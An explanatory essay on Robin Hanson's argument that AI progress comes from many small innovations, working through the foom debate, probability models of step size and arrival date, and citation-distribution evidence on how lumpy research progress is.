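# Many Small Innovations or Rare Breakthroughs: What the Size of Advances Implies for When Human-Level AI Arrives

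## The claim and the terms it uses

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human ability differ by a century or more. Part of that gap comes from disagreement about whether most technological progress comes from many modest improvements or a few large discoveries. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as an AI researcher, believes it comes mostly from modest improvements. He expects AI to advance the way most technologies do, and he concludes that human-level AI (AI that can do roughly every task a human can) is far off and unlikely to arrive unexpectedly early. Those who disagree suspect that intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found yet. If they are right, the arrival date (the year human-level AI first exists) depends on when somebody finds that core, which could be soon.

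### The argument in four premises

Hanson set out the argument at length in September 2019 for Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) is the transcript. Put as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances.
2. AI is no exception.
3. Much progress is still needed to reach human-level AI.
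4. The pace of progress will not rise greatly.

Therefore human-level AI is far off, and an early surprise is unlikely.

Hanson takes the claim about small advances from the research literature on innovation, which he reads as showing many small advances and occasionally a few bigger ones. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small complementary ideas before it works, which spreads its effect over time.

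He treats the claim that AI is no exception more as a default than as something he has proved. He thinks AI's future should look like the past of computer science and other technologies unless somebody shows that AI is special. He grants that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players of the board game Go, was an unusually large step, but he thinks it falls within the range of steps that computing has produced over the last 70 years.

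The distance (how much progress is still needed) is a matter of judgment, and Hanson trusts researchers with long and broad experience to judge it. They can look at an impressive demonstration and list the simplifications that made it possible. People without that experience tend to think human-level AI is near. Hanson recalls that in the 1960s many people thought a machine that could play chess could surely do anything.

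Hanson hedges the premise about pace, meaning progress per year in the same units as distance, more than the other premises. He projects past progress forward on the assumption that the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar, and he says that past experience stops being relevant if they change. AI that did a large part of AI research would be one such change. A critic can therefore attack the argument on this point without disputing anything about the size of innovations.

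The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. The "far off" half depends only on the distance to human-level AI and the pace of progress. Suppose the distance is 100 units and the pace is one unit a year. Then human-level AI is a century away, whether progress comes in a thousand small steps or five big ones. If the distance is only five units, small steps cover it in five years at the same pace. If the pace starts at one unit a year but doubles every ten years, the 100 units take about 30 years, whatever the size of the steps.

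Step size affects the other half, the chance of an early surprise. If every step is small, no single discovery can cover much of the distance, so the actual date should stay fairly close to the expected one. Large steps widen the range of possible dates. Someone can therefore accept everything Hanson believes about innovation and still expect human-level AI within a decade, if they think that less distance remains or that the pace is rising.

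### From takeoff to dates

Hanson used the premise about small advances in a different argument before he applied it to dates. In late 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used their shared blog to debate "foom", their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

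One of Hanson's first examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up typing and copying, which are a small part of intellectual work, and left thinking as slow as before. This single failed project fits both explanations, so it illustrates the premise but is weak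 evidence for it.

Three days after the Engelbart post, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, but that progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

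In 2008 Hanson accepted the premise about small advances but gave an earlier date for machine intelligence than he later would. He could hold both views because he saw a second route to machine intelligence, the emulation of a human brain in software, which trend projections put two to six decades away. He thought success with hand-coded AI was many decades off. He inferred little about the date from the small size of innovations, and used it to argue that no one system would suddenly take over.

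At the end of the debate, Yudkowsky came close to denying that AI is like other technologies. He wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. When Hanson summed up a live rematch in 2011, he said the key issue was the size and power of undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. His first reason for expecting few powerful ones was that, according to the innovation literature, "most value comes from many small innovations". He added that useful innovations of wide scope were rarer and usually needed many small supporting ones.

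Hanson usually called the opposite case "lumpy" by March 2018, when he asked on his blog whether recent AI progress was unusually lumpy. He was still thinking about takeoff, and wrote that a team that found a big lump might jump way ahead of its rivals. Without such lumps, he expected AI to change the world rapidly but in many places at once.

The 2019 interview moves the argument from takeoff to dates. When Long asked for his timeline, Hanson replied that nearly everyone accepts a fairly long median, so the open question is the probability of an early surprise, and he called lumpiness directly relevant to it. Bergal (2019) wrote afterwards that Hanson thinks human-level AI is a century away, perhaps several, while AI researchers tend to say 50 years. She gave lumpiness as his reason for expecting a lot of warning. His estimate of a century or more has a separate basis in what researchers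 reported about progress in their own subfields. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson returned to takeoff and still called very lumpy advances in technology quite rare.

### Arrival date and takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI and its effects grow around and after the arrival date. Since the same premise has served in arguments about both, it helps to see that date and speed can combine in any way:

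- Early and smooth: AI gets a little more useful every month, and by the early 2030s the gains have added up to human level.
- Early and sudden: within a few years a laboratory's system starts to improve itself and goes from modest to far beyond human in weeks.
- Late and smooth: AI takes over one occupation after another for 150 years, and economic growth picks up gradually.
- Late and sudden: human-level AI arrives in 2150, and the world economy then doubles every few months.

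People hold several of these views. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says AI has been "gradually but relentlessly" getting more useful for years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common near-synonym for human-level AI.) If that trend continues and not much distance remains, the result is the early and smooth case. The same article reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, which is the early and sudden case.

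Hanson himself expects human-level AI to arrive late but change the world suddenly. The magazine Return asked him for the year by which, with 50% confidence, a machine would match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he answered roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about the year but pretty sure that it would not come within thirty years. The reply is undated, but he wrote it when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He also expected the five years after arrival to change the world more than the last three hundred. A factory today produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The only thing that keeps the economy from doubling that fast is that factories don't make people, and AI workers would remove that limit.

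"Sudden" also conflates speed and concentration, which Hanson treats separately. His economy of 2150 grows extremely fast, but many firms and many AI systems share in the growth. Most of what he wrote about lumps before 2019 concerns concentration, and evidence that no single team will pull far ahead of the others in AI does not by itself show that AI will arrive late.

Forecasters also predict dates for milestones short of human-level AI, and these predictions need the same care. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could exist years before one that can do roughly everything people do.

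### What lumpiness measures

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which a few large advances account for total progress, but he gives no cutoff. The wiki page *Lumpiness*, which collects his uses of the word, includes the fair complaint that it is unclear how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy, or why a power law would not count.

The lumpiness of a field can be measured by its top share, the fraction of total innovation size that comes from the largest 1%, 10% or 20% of innovations in a given period. Size can mean performance gained, cost saved, economic value or citations received. The higher the top share, the lumpier the field. The top 1% would account for 1% of the total if all innovations were the same size, and for all of it if a single discovery produced the entire total.

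Whether progress looks lumpy depends on how it is measured. If ten improvements in a row each double a machine's speed, progress measured in doublings is perfectly smooth, because each improvement contributes a tenth of it. But the last improvement alone contributes about half of the total gain in raw speed. A claim that progress is or isn't lumpy therefore means little until its author names the scale.

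When a technology has a threshold, how lumpy its progress looks depends on what is measured. *Lumpiness* distinguishes a world in which each small insight makes an AI slightly better from one in which small insights pile up with almost no visible effect until one of them supplies a missing part. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the maximum yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Progress toward the bomb was extremely lumpy in yield, but it may have been quite smooth in the number of engineering problems solved. Hanson himself lists nuclear weapons among the exceptions to his rule. If human-level AI has a threshold of this kind, small innovations would not prevent a surprise for people who watch only performance, but anyone able to count the problems left to solve would still have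 warning.

Hanson uses "lumpy" to describe the size of innovations, whereas in accounting "lumpy" revenue is revenue that comes in unevenly over time. In a February 2019 post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he also separates the lumpiness of innovations from the lumpiness of tasks. Eric Drexler, a technology theorist, had argued that firms could supply powerful AI as many services, each with its own limited job. Drexler's argument is about how finely the work that AI does can be divided, and that work could be divided very finely even if a single discovery had made all the services possible.

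### A count and a share

Small innovations can be the majority by count without accounting for most of the total value, because a few large ones may be worth more than all the small ones combined.

Suppose two fields each have 1,000 innovations, 990 of them of size 1. In the first field, the other ten have size 10 each and make up 9% of the total of 1,090. In the second, the other ten have size 1,000 each and make up 91% of the total of 10,990. Although 99% of innovations are small in both fields, someone who wants to know when the second field will reach a goal should focus almost entirely on the ten large ones.

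Earthquakes behave like the second field. An earthquake one magnitude higher is roughly ten times rarer but releases about 32 times the energy, so nearly all earthquakes are small, while a few large ones release most of the energy. Hanson mentioned earthquakes in 2018 to make a different point, that one big event shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the distribution was lumpy to begin with.

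In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that most academic papers have few citations and that the few most-cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of all citations. Only the claim about the fraction supports his first premise, because most papers would have few citations in almost any field, whether or not its progress is lumpy.

### Top shares for two distributions

In 2018 Hanson quoted research that fitted a lognormal distribution to citations, and in 2019 he said that the value of tools follows a power law. Both distributions are skewed, with many small cases and a few large ones, but they can differ enormously in how much of the total the large ones account for.

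In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Let s² be the variance of that curve, so that a larger s means more inequality. Let z be the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that leaves a fraction p of the area to its right, and let Φ(x) be the area to the left of a point x. Weighting each innovation by its size moves the bell curve to the right by s and leaves its shape alone. The fraction of value above the cutoff is then the area of the shifted curve to the right of z:

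share of the top p = Φ(s − z)

If s² = 1.3, then s is about 1.14, and an innovation one standard deviation above the median is about three times the median size. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and s − z is −1.19, so the share is about 12%. The same calculation gives a share of about 44% for the top 10% and about 62% for the top 20%.

A Pareto distribution, the standard form of power law, has a heavier upper tail. The chance that an innovation exceeds size x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest size and a is the exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The cutoff for the top fraction p lies at m × p^(−1/a). The average size above any cutoff is a fixed multiple of that cutoff, namely a/(a − 1), and the average of the whole distribution is the same multiple of m. So innovations in the top group are on average p^(−1/a) times as large as innovations overall, and they make up a fraction p of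 the number. Multiplying the two gives

share of the top p = p^(1 − 1/a)

This works only for a above 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite and the few largest cases swamp the rest.

| Distribution of sizes | Top 0.1% | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1% | 5% | 22% | 34% |
| Lognormal, s² = 1.3 | 3% | 12% | 44% | 62% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 46% | 58% |
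| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 53% | 66% | 81% | 86% |

How lumpy a power law is depends on its exponent, which answers the question on the wiki page. A power law with an exponent of 3 is less lumpy than the lognormal, while one with an exponent of 1.1 puts two thirds of all value in the most valuable 1% of innovations.

Whether Hanson's first premise holds depends on which innovations count as "small." In the lognormal case, if "small" means everything outside the top 1%, small innovations hold 88% of the value and he is right by a wide margin. If it means the bottom four fifths, they hold 38% and he is wrong. With an exponent of 1.1, he is wrong under either definition. His second premise, that AI is no lumpier than other fields, would therefore rule out an early surprise only if those fields are far from the bottom row of the table.

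It is also hard to tell from data which row a field belongs in. The lognormal and the Pareto with exponent 1.5 give nearly the same shares to the top 10% and the top 20%, and they differ only among the very largest innovations. An early surprise would have to come from that group, and it contains few cases to study. With an exponent of 1.1, half of all value comes from about one innovation in 2,000. A sample of 100 innovations from such a field would have a 95% chance of including none of that size.

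## How the size of steps affects the date

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said human-level AI is more likely to arrive surprisingly early if progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI will come from a single discovery, and the average wait for it is two centuries. Then the chance that it arrives next year is about 1 in 200, and stays the same each year until it does. Hanson could see why people who expect this want to prepare now, because half a percent a year is a lot for something so important. But the less lumpy progress is, the closer the date will be to the average. With many small steps, he said, AI will take two centuries, give or take 10%.

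Hanson didn't derive either figure, but a short calculation reproduces both and shows how many steps separate them.

### Equal steps

Suppose human-level AI is N equal steps away, and the steps come at unpredictable times but at a constant average rate, like phone calls to a busy office. Let M be the average wait for all N steps, so the average wait for one step is M/N.

When events come at random at a constant rate, the wait for the next one follows an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that wait equals its average, M/N, and its variance is (M/N)². The variances of independent waits add up, so N waits have a total variance of N × (M/N)², which is M²/N. The square root gives the spread of the arrival date:

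standard deviation = M/√N

Four times as many steps halve the spread. The average wait stays at M.

The total wait follows a gamma distribution, and the chance of arrival by a given year comes from counting steps. In t years, x = Nt/M steps arrive on average, and the chance that exactly k arrive is e^(−x) × x^k/k!. Human-level AI arrives within t years unless fewer than N steps do, so

chance within t years = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(N−1)/(N−1)!)

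If human-level AI takes 200 years to arrive on average and requires only one step, the expected number of steps in the first 20 years, x, is 0.1, and the chance of arrival by then is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If it requires four steps, with the same mean, x is 0.4, and the chance that all four happen within 20 years is only 0.08%.

| Equal steps (mean wait 200 years) | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of dates | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years |
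|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 21 to 461 years | 9.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 141 years | 53 to 389 years | 1.8% | 26% |
| 4 | 100 years | 87 to 334 years | 0.08% | 14% |
| 10 | 63 years | 124 to 284 years | 1 in 9 million | 3% |
| 100 | 20 years | 175 to 226 years | negligible | negligible |

Hanson's "give or take 10%" corresponds to about 100 equal steps, but he doesn't need thousands of tiny innovations to rule out the next two decades. If human-level AI takes four large discoveries and their average total wait really is 200 years, it almost certainly won't arrive within 20 years. The chance that it arrives within a century falls more slowly as the number of steps grows, and is still 14% with four steps.

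The number of steps also affects how the hazard rate (the chance of arrival in the next year, given that AI hasn't arrived yet) changes over time. With a single discovery, it stays at half a percent no matter how many years pass without success. With four steps, it is low only while several remain. It starts at about 1 in 150 million, because all four would have to arrive within a year, and rises to 2% once three are done, four times the rate for the single discovery.

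### Unequal steps

Real innovations differ in size. Let c be the standard deviation of step size divided by its average, and let N now be the distance divided by the average step size. Covering the distance then takes about N steps.

Progress over a given period now varies both because the number of steps varies and because their sizes do. When steps come at random, the variance of their total is the expected number of steps times the average squared size. If the average size is 1, the average squared size is 1 + c². Over a period that brings N steps on average, total progress therefore averages N, with a variance of N(1 + c²). Progress that runs 10% slow delays arrival by roughly 10%, so the date has about the same relative spread as progress:

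(standard deviation / mean)² ≈ (1 + c²)/N

If all steps are equal, c is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For a lognormal distribution, 1 + c² equals e^(s²), which is 3.67 when s² = 1.3, as in the table of top shares. With a hundred such steps and a mean arrival time of 200 years, the standard deviation is about 38 years, compared with 20 for a hundred equal steps. Twenty-seven equal steps would give the same spread. The chance of arrival within a century is still below 1%. The formula is approximate partly because the last step usually overshoots the goal, which in this case makes the mean about four years later. So steps can differ a good deal in size without weakening Hanson's case much, provided there are many of them.

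The formula can fail when step sizes follow a power law. With a Pareto exponent of 3, c² is only 1/3, and 100 steps give a standard deviation of 23 years. But as the exponent falls toward 2, c grows without limit, and at 2 or below the variance of step size is infinite. The formula then gives an infinite spread for the date, which can't be right, because even steps of the smallest possible size would eventually cover the distance.

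The formula fails because it relies on large and small steps averaging out. When the exponent is below 2, they do so very slowly, since the largest step in a run can be as big as many of the others combined. Halving the relative spread of total progress takes four times as many steps when the variance is finite, about eight times as many when the exponent is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when it is 1.1.

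Suppose such a field has an exponent of 1.1. As before, the distance is 100 average steps, and one step arrives every two years. The rare innovations that account for half of all value, about one in 2,000, each cover more than nine tenths of the distance. Most runs of 100 steps include none of these innovations, and those runs cover only about half the distance on average. AI therefore usually takes longer than 200 years, though occasionally a single innovation covers nearly all the distance.

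The chance of such a discovery in the next 20 years is about 0.5%. That is vastly higher than for 100 equal steps, but only about a twentieth of the 9.5% for a single lump. Discoveries of that size would have to come about 20 times as often to match Hanson's 1-in-200 chance per year. So a heavy tail can make an early surprise possible without making it likely. Anyone who expects one also needs a reason to think giant steps are fairly frequent.

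### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that they come at a constant rate and that their sizes add.

Discoveries often come in clusters, because one discovery makes others possible. If 100 steps arrive in ten bundles of ten, the date varies as much as it would with ten steps, and the standard deviation is 63 years instead of 20. So a count of innovations can overstate how predictable the date is. Hanson's observation that a big idea needs many small ones before it works is a reason to think the date is more predictable. If those small ideas take 30 years to accumulate, the big idea adds to progress gradually over that time.

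The rate of discovery also varies. Booms and slumps in research widen the spread of possible arrival dates, and a steadily rising pace makes the mean date earlier.

Steps that each multiply performance add up only on a logarithmic scale, such as the number of doublings. Steps can also be added together only if they count toward the same total. If AI needs separate parts that different teams develop in parallel, extra progress on one part can't make up for a delay in another, so the date depends on the part that takes longest.

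### When the mean is uncertain

These calculations assume an average wait of 200 years. That average depends on the distance to human-level AI and the pace of progress, so a forecaster can be sure that progress is smooth and still have very little idea how long the average wait is.

Many small steps average out the luck of discovery but leave uncertainty about the remaining distance and the pace of progress as large as it was. Similarly, many coin tosses average out luck but not uncertainty about the coin's bias. A fair coin tossed 100 times will almost always give between 35 and 65 heads. If every possible bias is equally likely, then every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, even though the chance of heads on the first toss is still 50%.

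Suppose a forecaster thinks that 100 equal steps remain and that the average total wait is either 20 years or 200 years, with equal probability. If it is 20 years, the standard deviation is only two years, and AI will almost certainly arrive within 30 years. If it is 200 years, AI almost certainly won't arrive by then. The forecaster should therefore put the chance of arrival within 30 years at about 50%, even though progress is very smooth and the overall mean is 110 years. A forecaster who was certain that the average wait was 110 years would put the chance at practically zero.

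The size of steps hardly matters in this example. If a single discovery brought AI in both scenarios, the chance of arrival within 30 years would be 46%, slightly lower than with smooth progress, because a discovery that takes 20 years on average can easily take 40. About 98% of the variance in the smooth case comes from not knowing which scenario is true.

Even odds may seem too high for the 20-year scenario. If the forecaster gives it only 10%, the overall mean rises to 182 years, and the chance of arrival within 25 years is about 10%, compared with 12% for a single discovery with a known average wait of 200 years. A small doubt about the mean can therefore restore most of the early risk that small steps were supposed to remove. So the long median that, according to Hanson, nearly everyone accepts is compatible with a substantial chance of early arrival, whatever the size of the steps.

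Whether an early arrival would be a surprise depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster knows that 100 steps remain, but not whether they come at five a year or one every two years. Two years of watching would bring about ten steps in the first case and about one in the second, so the forecaster would soon know which scenario was true and, if the pace was fast, would have most of the 20 years left to prepare. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows steps come once every two years, but not whether 10 or 100 remain. The two scenarios would look the same until AI arrived in the shorter one, so counting steps would give no warning unless somebody could also see how many were left.

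Some forecasters give ranges so wide that most of their uncertainty must be about the mean. In *broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years from now. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress, which is a different threshold from human-level AI. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has a reputation for expecting AI very soon. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from about 1 year to at least 25.

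For a single discovery with a known average wait, the far end of the 80% range is 22 times the near end. Adding steps narrows the range, bringing that ratio down to about 4 with four steps and 1.3 with a hundred. Ord's far end is 33 times his near end, and Kokotajlo's is at least 25 times his. With a constant rate and a known mean, no number of steps would produce ranges that wide. Even if both men believed that AI progress was perfectly smooth, their ranges would still cover decades.

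### Whether anyone can judge the distance

Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts that if you have no idea how close AI is, its date remains fairly random even when progress isn't lumpy. But he said that "We can roughly guess that we're not almost there." For example, he said that if a field took many years to get halfway to its goal, it is much less likely to finish in the next five than a constant 1-in-200 chance per year would suggest.

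The arithmetic supports him on those five years if many steps remain. The field was 63 years old at the time of the interview, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, its usual starting point. Suppose it was halfway, with ten equal steps to go at the same pace. The chance of finishing within five years was then less than one in ten million, compared with about 2.5% if the annual chance was 1 in 200. With only one big step to go, the chance would have been 8%, so being halfway is reassuring only if several steps remain.

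However, the example gives much weaker support for a wait of two centuries. A field that gets halfway in 63 years and keeps the same pace needs about 63 more, which points to the early 2080s. At a constant pace, a remaining wait of 200 years would mean the field was about 24% of the way in 2019, while a wait of 20 years would mean it was about 76% of the way. To dismiss the 20-year scenario, somebody therefore had to be able to tell whether the field was a quarter or three quarters of the way there. Knowing that AI wasn't almost there was not enough, because that was true in both cases.

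AI's failure to arrive so far doesn't help much in predicting when it will. If AI depends on one discovery, every year of failure is some evidence that the discovery is hard. Tom Davidson worked through this case in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and assumed that each year of research since 1956 had an unknown chance of producing it. In one calculation he gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020, the lack of AGI had cut the weight on 1 in 10 from a third to about 7%. If AI depends on many small steps, the failure so far is much weaker evidence of how far away it is, because a field would have failed up to now whether it was 20 or 200 years from its goal.

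Davidson also calculated how his estimate changes if current research shows that AGI is at least a few years off. His central estimate, which averages over several ways of measuring research effort, was an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered this to 4.6%. That removed a little under half of the chance, and the rest remained because it came from later years. Hanson's "not almost there" likewise rules out only the near future.

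In another version of the model, AGI required several steps in sequence, each with its own unknown difficulty. As in the gamma calculation, this made arrival in the early decades much less likely. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI took about 50 years to overtake the one-step version's, and after that the two stayed within about a factor of two of each other. Davidson had set both versions to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years, so he wasn't testing whether more steps should mean a longer wait. He also made no assumption about how many steps were already complete, so it was possible that only one remained.

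The gamma model shows how much that last assumption matters. Small steps protect against an early surprise only to the extent that people can tell how many are left. Suppose human-level AI requires four equal steps that take 200 years in total on average, and 60 years have passed since the field began without it. An observer who knows that all four steps remain would put the chance of it arriving next year at 1 in 150 million, while one who knows that only one step remains would put it at 2%. An observer who can't tell how many remain would put it at about 0.18%, nearly all of it from the 9% chance that three steps are already done. That is more than a third of the 0.5% that worried Hanson in the single-discovery case.

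In some fields, forecasters can work out what fraction of the way to a target has been covered and extrapolate. Davidson gives the example of the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily for decades. Many measures of AI also rise over time, but forecasters disagree about which of them tracks the distance to human-level AI and what score would count as reaching it.

Hanson relies on the judgment of experienced researchers instead. He said in 2019 that they agreed almost uniformly that AI wasn't close, and that he would be very surprised to meet one with broad experience who thought a single further advance would be enough. Experts have a decent record on nearer goals. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared what happened with the years by which AI experts had thought specific milestones were 50% likely. The experts were too early on six and too late on six, mostly by small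 margins. For AI that could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, they gave 2019, and AI reached that level that year.

This is evidence that researchers can judge some distances without a consistent bias. But the tasks were well defined, and many were only a few years away. Judging whether a poker program is two years off or four is much easier than judging whether AI as a whole is a quarter or three quarters of the way to human level.

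Forecasts of more general AI have been far less stable. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. If the forecasters had known the distance and the pace, five years of progress would have shortened the wait by about five years, not 45. Ord also reports that in a large survey of AI researchers, expected waits became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023. These revisions show that people who followed the field closely were very unsure of the mean, or should have been. They don't prove that AI is near, because the newer forecasts could be as wrong as the older ones.

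Hanson never put much trust in researchers' forecasts, and he noted in the interview that their answers depend heavily on the wording. When asked when most people would lose their jobs, they gave times roughly twice as far off as when asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything. Small innovations can't justify his confidence that AI won't come early, so it has to rest on his own estimate, which he drew from researchers' reports on their subfields. In the two-scenario example, someone who wants to be 95% sure that AI won't arrive within 30 years has to be 95% sure that the 200-year mean is right.

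## What citation counts show

Hanson's main numerical evidence that AI is no exception comes from citations. If large advances attract more citations than small ones, then how unevenly citations are spread across a field's papers shows roughly how lumpy its progress is. Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are among the best and most concrete measures of lumpiness, and that they seem about equally lumpy in every field and period.

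### One curve for most fields

*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) proposes a fair way to compare papers from fields with very different citation habits, which is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Without this adjustment, a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. With it, all 14 fields studied fell on nearly the same curve, and a lognormal distribution with a variance of 1.3 fitted that curve well. Dividing every paper in a field by the same number doesn't change any paper's share of the total, so the similar curves mean that the top papers get a similar share of citations in each field. On the fitted curve, the top 1% of papers get about 12% of the citations.

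| Field (papers from 1999) | Papers | Average citations | Citations of top paper | Top paper's share of field total | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural economics and policy | 266 | 6.9 | 42 | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| Cybernetics | 704 | 8.5 | 100 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| Aerospace engineering | 1,070 | 5.7 | 95 | 1.6% | 1.4 |
| Developmental biology | 2,982 | 38.7 | 520 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Anesthesiology | 3,472 | 13.3 | 282 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
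| Mathematics | 8,440 | 6.0 | 191 | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Microbiology | 9,761 | 21.5 | 803 | 0.4% | 1.0 |

The other seven fields were allergy, astronomy, biology, hematology, neuroimaging, nuclear physics and tropical medicine, with variances between 1.1 and 1.4. With a variance of 1.0, the top 1% of papers get about 9% of the citations, and with a variance of 1.8, they get about 16%. The top paper of 1999 got no more than 2.3% of the total in any of the 14 fields. Cybernetics, the only computing field, matched the common curve, but 704 papers are too few to show much about the rarest and largest advances.

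Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues restated the result more strongly in *Science of science*, a March 2018 review in the journal *Science*. They call the rescaled distributions "essentially indistinguishable for all disciplines" in the text, but write "most disciplines" in the caption of their graph. Hanson quoted the caption on his blog that month.

Most fields, but not all, have about the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested this on about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields. They picked out the 10% of all papers with the most citations relative to their field's average. If all fields shared one distribution, about 10% of each field's papers would be in this group, and chance would put only about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. But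 55 fields were outside that range, with extremes of 7% in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treated uncited papers. Radicchi and colleagues excluded them and reported that including them made no difference. Waltman and colleagues found that including them made a substantial difference, because in some engineering fields about two thirds of papers had no citations. When they also excluded uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with 14 expected by chance.

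Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases*, then analyzed about three million papers. They agreed that dividing by the average doesn't put every field on the same curve, because some curves also differ in shape. For example, the number of papers drops faster at high citation counts in agronomy than in genetics. A second adjustment, raising citations to a field-specific power, put nearly all fields on one curve, with about the same power for most of them. A lognormal distribution was a good approximation, but an exact lognormal failed their statistical test in most fields.

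Hanson's claim that lumpiness is the same in every period needs more qualification. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag 2022) reviews a study which found that a few percent of papers attracted 80% of citations in the early twentieth century. By the Second World War, 25–30% of papers accounted for that share. Science may have been lumpier in the early years, or papers may have cited less, which would have left most work uncited. Another study in Traag's review supports the second explanation, because the ratio of references to papers predicted the number of uncited papers quite well.

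Researchers also disagree about the shape of the upper tail. Fortunato and colleagues report that it follows a power law. But Brzezinski (2015), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, rejected a power law for about half the fields in the Scopus database, and in the rest he usually couldn't distinguish a power law from the alternatives. The early power-law estimates that Traag lists correspond to Pareto exponents of about 1.5 to 2, which would give the top 1% of papers between 10% and 22% of citations, compared with 66% for an exponent of 1.1. Still, with exponents of 2 or less, large and small steps would average out slowly, so the tail's shape affects how far the arrival date could differ from its mean.

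### Hanson's test for machine learning

In 2018 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that he would change his mind if citations in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) were unusually concentrated, as they should be if its research is much lumpier than other research. He thought enough papers existed to test even the claim that only machine learning was unusual, and only in the previous five years. He expected machine learning to look much like other fields.

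Under the common curve, the baseline for this test, the top 1% of a year's papers get about 12% of the citations. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all papers have equal citations to almost 1 when one paper has them all, should be about 0.58. If the top 1% of machine-learning papers got 30% of the citations instead, a lognormal would need a variance of about 3.2 to match that share, well outside the range that Radicchi and colleagues found.

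Hanson gave no figures for machine learning, and it isn't clear that anyone has since run the test in the form he described, though suitable data exist. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown* (2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and measures their influence with statistics such as median citations. A conference's median would be the same whether its top paper had a thousand citations or a hundred thousand. Talking Machines' *Citation Statistics of Machine Learning Papers* plots how citations divide among the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and notes that one 2015 paper on object detection was clearly ahead of the rest. The test depends on how large a share of the citations that paper received, since every field has a top paper.

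*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) comes closer, with a method for calculating a Gini coefficient of citations to computer-science papers for each calendar year. But the method counts that year's citations to papers of all ages, so a famous old paper can outweigh all the new ones. It also leaves out papers that nobody cited that year. Kim, Adolph and colleagues warn that inequality measures need careful interpretation when many papers have few or no citations, so a change in this coefficient could reflect a change in how many papers get one or two citations.

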